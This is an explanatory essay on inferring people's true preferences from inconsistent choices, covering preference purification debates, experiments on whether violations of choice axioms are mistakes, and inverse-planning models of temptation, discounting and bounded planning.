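Someone who rents a documentary but watches a thriller instead may feel she is letting herself down, or she may think a thriller is the right film when she is tired. Economists face the same uncertainty when people's choices break the usual rules of rational choice. Traditional welfare economics assumes that everyone has stable preferences and judges a policy by how well it satisfies them. But if someone's choices contradict each other, it is unclear which preferences the policy should satisfy. Many behavioural economists treat the contradictions as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*.

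### Removing the errors

In a well-known experiment, researchers offered one group of students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave each student in a second group a mug and asked at which prices she would sell it. Everyone would go home with either a mug or some money, so both groups faced the same options. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that the difference seems irrational, but point out that it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

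Other errors are easier to identify. When several companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so it is reasonable to call this a mistake.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler apply the idea of mistakes much more widely. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take the most prominent food on the counter. The manager has to put something at the front, and Sunstein and Thaler think she should try to make customers better off by the customers' own standards. They judge this by what a customer would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This test resembles the ideal-advisor theories, but they offer it as practical guidance for managers and governments.

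Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues propose a way to calculate purified preferences. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor first fits a psychological model to her answers, with one number for how much she dislikes losses and others for how she distorts probabilities. The doctor then replaces these numbers with the values a perfectly rational person would have, and uses the corrected model to choose. In the terms of inverse reinforcement learning, this assigns loss aversion and distorted probabilities to the planner, and everything else to the reward function. The method works only if that assignment is right. The assignment may be wrong for a patient who cares more about losing her sight than about gaining an equally large benefit, because she may be expressing a value rather than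 making a mistake.

### A more cautious method

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an approach that assumes less. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the planner first lists features of a situation that shouldn't matter, such as the position of the food. If someone chooses fruit over cake wherever the two are on the counter, the planner concludes that fruit is better for her. If her choice depends on their position, the planner draws no conclusion.

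This can leave many pairs of options unranked, so Bernheim and Rangel allow the planner to discard choices made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to notice or process information, or to carry out what she wanted to do. The planner has to accept any ambiguity that remains.

A student might value a mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, but at $7.12 when selling it. Either way, she takes the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug, so a planner can rank those options. At $5, she takes the money when choosing but keeps the mug when selling. She can understand both versions of the question, so the planner has no grounds for discarding either answer and can't say whether she is better off with the mug or with $5.

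The method gives a more useful answer about electricity, because a confusing table of tariffs impairs understanding. The smoker is harder to classify. She decides on Sunday to abstain, and on Monday she smokes. If the planner knew that cravings impair her ability to do what she wants, he could discard Monday's choice. But he would need evidence of that beyond the two choices, which look equally deliberate.

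### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, though they don't accuse economists of believing this literally. The inner agent knows what it wants, and the shell distorts its decisions through inattention, poor memory and weak self-control. They object that purification works only if people can form consistent preferences whenever nothing interferes, and that psychologists have not found such an ability.

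Infante and colleagues doubt that it helps to identify the inner agent with "System 2", the slow, reflective thinking that many psychologists contrast with fast, automatic "System 1". System 1 evolved first, and System 2 seems to have developed partly to support it when it runs into difficulty. So there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

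They develop the objection with the story of Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited intelligence, knowledge and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake will do to his health and how much he will enjoy it, but he still has to decide how much the pleasure matters compared with the health. If his reasons don't settle this, he can take whichever dessert is in front of him without making an error. So even if all of Joe's errors were removed, his choices might still depend just as much on how the counter is arranged.

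Hausman uses "preference" to mean something close to a person's better judgement about two options. He thinks sound reasoning rules out some combinations of preferences, such as preferring the cake only when it is at the front, but he doesn't think it must produce a ranking of every pair of options.

Hausman replied that we can often tell what someone really prefers without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do.

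In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer that the regret may also depend on context. When Joe looks in the mirror and notices his waistline, he regrets the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria hungry with only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted not bringing more. He also values spontaneity and small pleasures, and sees no reason always to keep his resolutions. Asking Joe which situation shows his "true" self doesn't settle the matter, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

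This is a good reason not to rely on a single regret, but a pattern of regrets is better evidence. If Joe regretted the cake at his desk, on the bus and at breakfast, and hardly ever regretted the fruit, it would be strange to say that his two points of view were equally representative. Smokers' regret looks more like this, since most say in surveys that they would not start again. Infante and colleagues show that purified preferences may not exist in every case, but they may still exist in some.

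### Coherence without an inner agent

Purification could also work without assuming any hidden reasoning. Philosophers use *structural rationality* for the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, however she arrived at them. Someone who plans to be in both Leeds and Paris at noon on Friday is structurally irrational, and we can see this without knowing how she made her plans. In the same way, an economist could say that Joe's preferences conflict and look for a consistent set that preserves as much as possible of what he thinks. The economist need not claim that an agent inside Joe already has that set.

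This version avoids the psychological objection but not the problem of the mugs. A student could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12, $5 or $7.12 both times. Coherence alone doesn't determine which value the student should adopt, just as it didn't determine whether Huckleberry Finn should change his behaviour or his belief.

SuperReasoner's case implies a more general limit. An economist might want purification to meet three conditions:

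- It removes only genuine errors of reasoning.
- It adds no values that the person doesn't hold.
- It gives one ranking of every pair of options, which stays the same in every context.

No method can meet all three conditions for someone like SuperReasoner. He makes no errors, so there is nothing to remove, and his choices still vary with the counter. To get a fixed ranking, the economist must either call one of his choices an error when it isn't, or supply a ranking of cake and fruit that SuperReasoner doesn't have. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this problem by dropping the third condition.

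None of this shows how often real people resemble SuperReasoner. Some people contradict themselves by accident and would be glad to know. Experimenters have shown people their own contradictions and let them choose again to find out how many do.

### Transitivity and independence

These experiments use formal rules of choice, which economists call axioms. *Transitivity* requires that if someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa, she also chooses tea over cocoa. A traditional argument for the rule is that people who break it can lose money. If she instead prefers cocoa to tea, she might pay a penny to swap cocoa for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea, and a third to swap tea for cocoa, which would leave her with the drink she started with.

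Under *independence*, a person's preference between two gambles should not depend on the part they share. Suppose someone prefers a train ticket to a theatre ticket and is offered a choice between two coin tosses that have the same result on tails. If one wins her the train ticket on heads and the other wins her the theatre ticket, she should prefer the first.

That sounds hard to deny, but many people deny it in practice. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous example, which the American statistician Leonard Savage later rewrote as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

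| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 because Gamble 1 guarantees half a million dollars. The same people often choose Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 because the chances of winning are similar and Gamble 4's prize is much bigger. Together, these choices break the independence rule. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 give the same result whichever gamble is chosen, so only the first 11 tickets should matter, and for those tickets the two pairs are identical.

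Savage made the same choices when he first saw the problem, although they contradicted his own theory. After writing out the tickets, he reversed one choice and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. His view is understandable, because a person who turned down a certain $500,000 and then drew ticket 1 might never forgive herself. She would have less to regret in Gamble 4, where she would probably have won nothing anyway.

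### Endorse, choose, reconcile

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people would react as Savage did. They define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she understood the rule and what it implies for her choices. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw rules as diagrams of coloured circles, which stood for unspecified lotteries paying up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, and this could affect how much money they took home. For example, someone who accepted transitivity, and chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A instead of C. There were six standard rules, six that prescribed the opposite (C instead of A in this example), and six meaningless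 ones that helped to disguise the study's purpose. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites to find out whether people would accept any rule an experimenter showed them.

In the second stage, participants chose between real lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked as likely to make people break the rules. In the third stage, they showed each participant every conflict between a rule she had accepted and her lottery choices. They explained on the screen, in neutral language, what she would have chosen if she had followed the rule. She could then change her lottery choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither.

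Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10%. But people who had accepted a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

There were 468 conflicts with the standard rules. Participants changed their lotteries to fit the rule in 47% of them, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. The results varied a great deal between rules:

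| Rule | What it requires | Changed lotteries to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Make the same choice every time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Don't switch when the part two gambles share is replaced | 55% | 0% | 41% |
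| Independence | If you choose A over B, choose A mixed with C over B mixed with C | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Choose A over B if A gives a better chance of beating any given sum | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both or made a change that still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, but don't say that all are. The results for the opposite rules are a reason for further caution, because in 20% of conflicts with them, participants changed their lotteries to fit a rule that makes no sense. Some people evidently change their choices because they are confused or like following rules. But participants gave up the opposite rules in 35% of conflicts, much more often than they gave up the standard ones, so confusion and a liking for rules can't explain the whole result.

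The unresolved conflicts are harder to interpret. A person may endorse a rule in general and think this case is an exception, much as someone who believes in keeping promises might break one to visit a sick friend. Or she may be tired of answering questions. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise a given rule and 40% the last time. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was much larger in a version of the experiment that gave people more conflicts.

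Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people. This time 75% accepted the rule and 25% accepted its opposite. When people found that they had broken the rule, they changed their lotteries in 31% of cases, the same rate as for the opposite rule. So this experiment gives no evidence that people see violations of independence in particular as something to correct.

The participants also took a test on which people score higher if they check their first thought. Below-average scorers were about twice as likely to change their lotteries to satisfy independence as to give up the rule (36% and 17%). Above-average scorers were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). If violations of independence were simply slips, one would expect the more reflective people to favour the rule at least as strongly as everyone else.

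### Rule by rule

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment. They reproduced all of the published figures but objected to some of the statistics. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated every conflict as a separate observation, although one person could supply many, and some rules had four lottery questions while another had one. Bayle and colleagues corrected for the repeated answers and analysed each rule separately.

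Overall, people were still more likely to change their lotteries to fit a standard rule than to fit an opposite one. But the difference was statistically significant for only two of the six rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see only violations of these two rules as mistakes.

That conclusion is too strong for the consistency rule. Participants changed their lotteries in 79% of conflicts with it, the highest rate for any rule. The comparison was not statistically significant because very few participants had accepted the opposite rule, which left only seven conflicts to compare with. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The evidence on branch independence is also thin, with 22 conflicts for the standard rule and eight for its opposite. The result is more informative for independence, because the larger online experiment found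 no difference either.

Bayle and colleagues recruited 451 Americans online for their new experiment, which tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had accepted and broken the rule changed their lotteries to fit it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the pattern, but 21% is far below the 78% in the original laboratory experiment. The online participants may have paid less attention, since 51% of them accepted the opposite rule. So people can leave most of their violations uncorrected, even when they want to follow the rule and have a chance to revise their choices.

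Bayle and colleagues suggest that people corrected violations of some rules less often because those rules are more complicated. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixing lotteries, so a person might break one, read an explanation, and still not see the problem. But the paper also suggests that people who break independence are rejecting the rule. Only the first explanation makes the violation a mistake. The original data don't fit the second especially well. Someone who had thought about independence and rejected it would presumably give it up, but people did so in only 16% of cases and left the conflict in place in 47%.

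Humphrey and Kruse had 147 students choose between gambles like those of Allais, then read an argument for the choices they had not made. Of the 60 who had broken the independence rule, 32 switched to following it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to the choices Allais defended. The number of students breaking the rule therefore barely changed, from 60 before reading to 59 after.

Many students in each group ignored the argument, so they were not simply doing as they were told. Their reaction also depended on how they had broken the rule. Some had made the reverse of Allais's choices, taking the risk in the first pair and playing safe in the second. Nobody has offered a good justification for this pattern, and most of these students corrected themselves. At the end, only 11 of the 147 students made such choices, while 50 made the choices Allais defended. People seem more willing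 to call a violation a mistake when they can't think of a reason for it.

### Regret as a reason

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, built their experiment around violations that have a possible reason. Suppose a single random draw determines what three lotteries pay:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
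| Lottery B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates finding out that she missed a much better prize might choose B over A, to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14. She might choose C over B, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9. But between A and C she might choose A, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. These choices break transitivity, but she consistently aims to avoid painful regrets, and the worst possible regret is different in each pair.

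Herweg and colleagues kept the three stages but left out the absurd rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also called the rules "choice assistants" and presented the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay on the same draw. In the last stage, participants reviewed all their choices related to a rule together, including those that didn't conflict with it. The main analysis covers 237 participants in Bonn and four rules: transitivity, dominance, branch independence, and what they call consistency, which requires people to treat lotteries alike if they offer the same odds of each prize.

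A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing her lottery choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up not accepting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 combinations of a person and a rule fell into one of these two groups, and about 70% of those were intentional. In most of the other cases, the person had never broken the rule. The remaining 16% of the combinations were too ambiguous to classify, for instance because someone accepted a rule and went on breaking it.

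When Herweg and colleagues classified participants instead of violations, 55% showed some behaviour that was hard to interpret. Among the rest, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke them only intentionally. The 70% figure therefore applies to clear violations and doesn't mean that 70% of people reject rational choice.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that the two teams counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked for mistakes only among participants who had accepted a rule at the start. Someone who declined the rule, broke it and was happy to go on breaking it never entered their figures. Herweg and colleagues included such people, then repeated their analysis without them:

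| Rule | Accepted at the start | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, only those who accepted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

(The shares are of the violations they could classify as either intentional or mistaken.)

Leaving those people out reduced the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every rule. This explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Among people who had accepted transitivity, 43% of the clear violations were still intentional. In Ohio, people who had accepted transitivity and then violated it gave up the rule in only 5% of cases.

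Including everyone also has a drawback, because someone could decline a rule without rejecting it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a person who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has no strong reason to hand over her choice. In Bonn, about 71% of the violations classed as intentional came from people who declined the rule at the start and never changed their minds. Some of them had surely thought about it and preferred their own choices. Others may have wanted to choose for themselves, or not followed the explanation, and then left everything as it was, in which case "intentional" overstates how deliberate their violations were.

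The choice of lotteries probably also matters. Bayle and colleagues point out that one lottery was plainly better than the others in two of the original experiment's three tests of transitivity. Anyone who violated transitivity in those tests had probably not been paying attention and would be glad to correct the mistake. The lotteries in Bonn gave people a reason to violate it. Both results about transitivity can therefore be right, because people can violate it carelessly with some lotteries and deliberately with others.

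It is less clear that regret motivated people in Bonn. Herweg and colleagues showed the lotteries to another 112 participants in the plainer format that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, which doesn't reveal what the other lottery would have paid on the same draw. If people were breaking the rules to avoid regret, fewer of the violations should have been intentional in this format. But the intentional share was 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 87% for branch independence, much as before. These people may have had other reasons for breaking the rules, or may have preferred their own judgement to the rules.

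How often participants violated dominance depended heavily on the format. When the lotteries were laid out draw by draw, or described in words that gave the same information, 52% of participants chose a worse lottery at least once, but none did in the plain format. Most people will therefore follow this rule if they can see that it applies. Yet 45% of the clear violations in the more detailed formats counted as intentional, which again suggests that this category includes some people who didn't see that the rule applied.

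Nobody has yet varied all these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The absurd rules, the name "choice assistant" and the joint review of related choices all changed together between the Ohio and Bonn studies. An experiment that changed only one of them would be more informative than another that changed them all.

### What an observer can assume

In these studies, many people change their choices once they see that those choices conflict with a rule, but a fair number understand the rule, break it and want to go on doing so. An observer therefore can't assume that every broken rule is a mistake or that every choice is the person's considered view. Whether people regard a deviation as a mistake depends on the rule, the person and whether the case offers a reason to break the rule.

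Two people might both choose B over A, C over B, and A over C from the regret lotteries. The first looks at her choices, says "That can't be right", and switches to C over A. She regards her original choice of A as a mistake, so a model of her values should give more weight to the revised one. The second says that he would hate to miss the €24, and changes nothing. A model of his values needs to include regret in the reward function, because treating his choice of A as random error would lead to advice he doesn't want. Since their original choices are identical, an observer has to ask them or let them choose again to tell which of them made a mistake.

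A revised choice comes closer to an idealised judgement, since the person knows more when she makes it, but it is still imperfect evidence because she may be tired, confused or eager to please. It would help to ask her for a reason and let her revise again another day. Cailloux and Meinard's test of whether a person keeps her judgement after hearing counter-arguments would also be useful, especially if she heard arguments on both sides.

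All of these experiments used small lotteries, and the participants were mostly students or people recruited online. The experiments provide little evidence about temptation, where people may already know that they are going against their own judgement. For example, a smoker who wants to quit doesn't need to be shown that buying cigarettes conflicts with that goal.

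## Models that build in the causes of deviation

A softmax model implies that someone who smokes on nineteen occasions out of twenty likes smoking, because it allows only for random errors. An observer who suspects temptation can build it into the model instead. The observer specifies how a person with given values and a given weakness would act, then infers both the values and the weakness from what the person did.

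Ordinary people may do something similar when they interpret each other's behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, Baker and colleagues proposed in 2009 that people understand an action through "inverse planning", working out what the person must have wanted for the action to make sense. A later version allowed for false beliefs. If a man looks for milk in an empty fridge, for example, we assume he wants milk and thinks there is some.

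### Bayes' rule and a packet of biscuits

Suppose an observer thinks that 80% of the people in an office like biscuits, and that the other 20% would rather not eat them but struggle to resist an open packet. In both groups, 90% take a biscuit from an open packet. If the packet is in a cupboard, 60% of the people who like biscuits fetch a biscuit, but only 10% of the reluctant eaters do.

A new colleague takes a biscuit from an open packet on Monday and leaves the cupboard alone on Tuesday. A biscuit lover would do both with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and a reluctant eater with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Bayes' rule multiplies these by the initial probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.288 and 0.162, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability that the colleague is a reluctant eater rises from 20% to 36%. Only Tuesday's choice changed the estimate, because both kinds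 of people were equally likely to take the biscuit on Monday.

Evans and colleagues apply the same rule to a much larger range of possible people. Each possible person has:

- a utility for each outcome;
- beliefs, such as how likely a restaurant is to be open;
- a type, which determines whether she discounts the future and whether she foresees the effects;
- a number *k* for how strongly she discounts; and
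- the softmax parameter α, for how reliably she picks what seems best to her.

At the start, every value within a fixed range is equally likely. The program goes through a grid of combinations, calculates how probable the observed actions would be for each, and applies the rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The result is a *joint posterior*, which gives a probability for every combination of values, beliefs and biases.

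### A doughnut shop on the way to the café

Most people care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward that is *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is worth $100 to a person and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, she takes the $100 instead. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage per day would never reverse her plan, because one more day would always reduce the value by the same proportion.

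The same thing can happen to Alice, the diner who set out for the vegetarian café and ended up in the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a doughnut is worth +10 at first and then −10, when Alice feels sick, while a vegetarian meal is worth −10 at first and then +20. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 0 in total and the meal 10.

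Alice has a *k* of 1. She starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café, which is further along the same road. The doughnut is worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 to her, and the meal is worth −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19, so she sets out for the café. The values change as she walks:

| Steps left to the doughnut shop | Doughnut | Vegetarian meal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
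| 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.67 |

One step from the shop, the doughnut becomes the more attractive option, and at the door it is three times as attractive.

These numbers would describe Alice equally well whether she walks in thinking she should carry on to the café or has persuaded herself that a doughnut is fine. Evans and colleagues take her values to be the undiscounted ones, which favour the café. In doing so, they assume which part of her behaviour is the mistake, and observing her walk can't confirm that assumption.

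### Naive and sophisticated planners

Alice is a *naive* discounter. When she sets out, she assumes she will keep ranking the options as she does now, so she expects to reach the café. A *sophisticated* discounter is just as impatient but correctly predicts her impatience.

Naive and sophisticated planners both calculate the value of an action by adding its discounted reward to the expected value of whatever they will do next, but they predict what they will do next differently. At the start, a naive Alice expects that when she reaches the doughnut shop, she will still treat the doughnut as three steps away. A sophisticated Alice knows that she will treat it as zero steps away once she is at the door.

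Evans and colleagues call their sophisticated diner Beth. Suppose she has the same values and *k* as Alice. She can also go to a nearer branch of the doughnut shop, two steps away in another direction, or reach the café by a seven-step detour that avoids doughnuts. Beth knows that the short route would end in a doughnut, worth 0.5 to her now. The nearer branch is worth 0.83 and the detour 0.97, so she takes the detour.

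If the detour took nine steps, it would be worth only 0.82, and Beth would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop. An observer might then think she liked doughnuts best, when she had actually predicted that she couldn't pass them without stopping. Professor Procrastinate's refusals can mislead an observer in the same way.

Economists often treat demand for commitment devices, such as a savings account that blocks withdrawals, as evidence of sophistication, meaning that people foresee their own bias towards the present. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) estimates this bias from people's choices, using a formula with one factor for the bias and another for ordinary discounting. The method relies on people being sophisticated, and it does not readily extend to those who are partly or wholly naive about their bias. This is a serious restriction,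 because naive people do not foresee how far they will depart from their plans.

### What one walk can show

An observer who sees Alice walk into the doughnut shop, and who assumes softmax choice without discounting, can explain it in two ways. She may like doughnuts more than vegetarian food, but then she would probably have gone to the nearer branch. Or her choices may be very noisy. If the meal is worth 10 more to her than the doughnut, she would go in by mistake only about once in 22,000 times at α = 1, so α would have to be much lower. But with discounting at *k* = 1, the probability that she goes in is 97%.

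The walk also shows roughly how much Alice values the meal. Suppose its later reward is unknown, the other numbers are as before, and she makes no random errors. At the start, she would go to the nearer doughnut shop unless the later reward was above 17.5. At the door, she would resist the doughnut if the later reward was above about 33. So if she sets out for the café and gives in on the way, the later reward must be between those two numbers. Similarly, in the model of Evans and colleagues, if Alice is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut, but not so much more that she would have resisted.

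This range depends on how impatient she is:

| Discount strength *k* | Later reward of the meal that fits the walk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 to 21 |
| 1 | 17.5 to 33 |
| 2 | 19 to 61 |

An observer therefore can't infer both how much Alice values the meal and how impatient she is from a single walk. A joint posterior represents this by giving high probability to pairs that together explain the walk, such as a very good meal and strong discounting. Her choices on other occasions can narrow the possibilities. For example, if Alice walked past the same shop for a meal with a later reward of 25, *k* would have to be less than 1.

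False beliefs add more possible explanations for a choice. Beth's detour takes her past a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and she might not have known, perhaps she wanted noodles and settled for the café. Evans and colleagues find that the two unknowns, what she believed about the shop and how much she likes noodles, are linked. If Beth was confident that the shop was open, the best explanation for her walk is that she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she likes them.

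### Two doughnuts and one vegetarian meal

In another example from Evans and colleagues, the same diner is observed three times. She eats doughnuts twice and once takes Beth's long route to the café. A model without time inconsistency implies that she prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was noise. A model with time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because temptation can explain both doughnut choices, while the long detour is hard to explain unless she prefers the café.

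A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, which is reasonable for three observations, and it rises if the observer initially thinks very noisy choices are less likely. The result also shows that counting someone's choices can suggest the wrong preference, even when the observer has no other information about what she wants.

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw the same conclusions. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier walks on which the same person had gone to the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Those who saw Alice's walk gave the highest rating to the explanation that the doughnuts had tempted her, ahead of a wish for variety, a preference for doughnuts, and the café being too far away. Those who saw Beth's walk gave the highest rating to the explanation that she was avoiding temptation.

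A second experiment left out the earlier walks and didn't tell people what the diner knew. The participants, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs and ordinary preferences. One explanation was that the diner hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop. The model also rated temptation lower here, because temptation explains the walk only if the values fall within a fairly narrow range.

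In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two trips for doughnuts and the one to the café, and 54% concluded that the diner preferred the café. The model's 0.59 is not directly comparable, because it is a degree of confidence rather than a share of people. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, the 54% is also consistent with an even split. The first experiment is better evidence that people take temptation into account, although its participants already had reason to think the diner liked the café.

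None of the experiments used a diner with real preferences, so they can't show that either the model or the people got the answer right. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human opinion is a priority for future work.

### Promises, mountains and mental arithmetic

Evans and colleagues also apply the method to someone who promises a friend comments on a paper, with eight days until the deadline, and never writes them. Writing the comments lowers her utility by 1, and each later day until the deadline adds a benefit *R*, because early comments are more useful. If she promises today and writes tomorrow, she gets the benefit for six days. Without discounting, this is worth doing if *R* is more than about 0.17.

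With *k* = 1, she thinks today that the plan is worthwhile if *R* is more than 0.41. But tomorrow she will prefer to wait another day unless *R* is more than 1. So if *R* is between 0.41 and 1, she promises sincerely but never does the work. An observer who ignored discounting would conclude that *R* was less than 0.17 and that she had promised by accident. In the simulations of Evans and colleagues, the inferred value of helping the friend was low either way, but it was higher if the model allowed for discounting.

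Another example involves risk rather than delay. A hiker climbs the taller of two peaks for the better view, despite a small risk of disaster. If he judges the risk by imagining a few outings, he may not imagine any that end badly. If the risk is 1 in 100 and he imagines ten outings, none of them will end badly about 90% of the time. An observer who assumed he had calculated the risk exactly would overestimate how much he wanted the view.

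Researchers have to model each of these biases differently, because discount strength is a single number, a false belief is a set of probabilities, and the hiker's shortcut is a procedure. *What are biases, anyway?* makes this point more formally and expresses doubt that any one simple model of preferences and biases can be universal.

A formula that fits people's choices may not identify their cause. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether people discount delayed payments hyperbolically partly because the payments are hard to evaluate. Hyperbolic discounting was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, and it increased when the researchers made the problems more complicated. It also appeared, almost unchanged, in problems that required similar calculations but involved no delay.

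Someone might therefore take $100 today because she finds it hard to work out what a later payment is worth. A calculator would help her more than a savings account that blocks withdrawals, and unlike Beth, she would have no reason to avoid temptation. These results are about money, though, and difficult arithmetic seems unlikely to explain much of Alice's behaviour at the door of the doughnut shop.

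### Short plans and confused goals

People also fail to get what they want because they didn't think far enough ahead. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, allow for mistakes at three levels:

- Goals. Someone who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks temporarily aims for "paer".
- Plans. Someone leaves the house without thinking about how she will get back in, and locks herself out.
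- Actions. Someone drops a block in the wrong place.

In one model, a person plans a few steps, carries them out, and then plans again. The length of each plan varies at random. While planning, she mostly considers moves that seem to bring her closer to the goal, but she can misjudge which ones do. In a maze, for example, she might go by distance and forget that some doors are locked.

Alanqary and colleagues tested this with animated puzzles. In one, a character heading for a red gem uses a key to open the first of two doors, without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. People could tell that the character wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although the gem was already out of reach. The new model inferred the same goal. A softmax model instead shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one the character could reach without a key, because it assumes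 that the character has planned the whole route. Similarly, when a character spelled "paer", the softmax model favoured "reap" as the intended word because it was fewer moves away.

Across 16 gem puzzles, the new model's answers correlated at 0.87 with the average answers of 18 people. Across 16 block puzzles, they correlated at 0.86 with the average answers of 27 people. The new model fitted people's answers better overall than the softmax model, but not for every kind of mistake. Models that allowed only for slips of the hand did slightly better when the character made a slip. The softmax model also did well on short-sighted plans in the block puzzles, perhaps because the character corrected them within a move or two.

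When Alanqary and colleagues asked directly, participants noticed most of the mistakes but correctly identified slips of the hand only 20% of the time. People can evidently work out what someone wants without being able to say what went wrong. But the researchers designed the puzzles to contain the kinds of mistakes their model includes, so the results don't show how often real people make them.

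Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, used real behaviour, including human chess games, to test a model that estimates how much thinking a person does before acting. It performed as well as or better than softmax models at predicting chess moves and inferring people's goals from their routes, and its estimates of how much chess players thought were correlated with their skill. This correlation makes sense because a weak player who wants to win tends to miss threats several moves away rather than blunder at random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) continues this line of work by letting foresight depend on the person's situation.

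### People who are still finding out what they like

All of these models assume that people know how much they would enjoy each outcome. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Someone who joins a film service might try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. If she started with westerns and the service treated her first few choices as considered ones, it might recommend westerns for months.

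What an observer can learn from her depends on how she learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a *no-regret* learner. She loses some enjoyment by experimenting instead of always watching her favourite genre, but her average loss per film shrinks towards zero. The observer can assume that her favourite genre is the one she watched last. This is often wrong at first, but in the long run relying on it loses no more enjoyment on average than her own experiments do.

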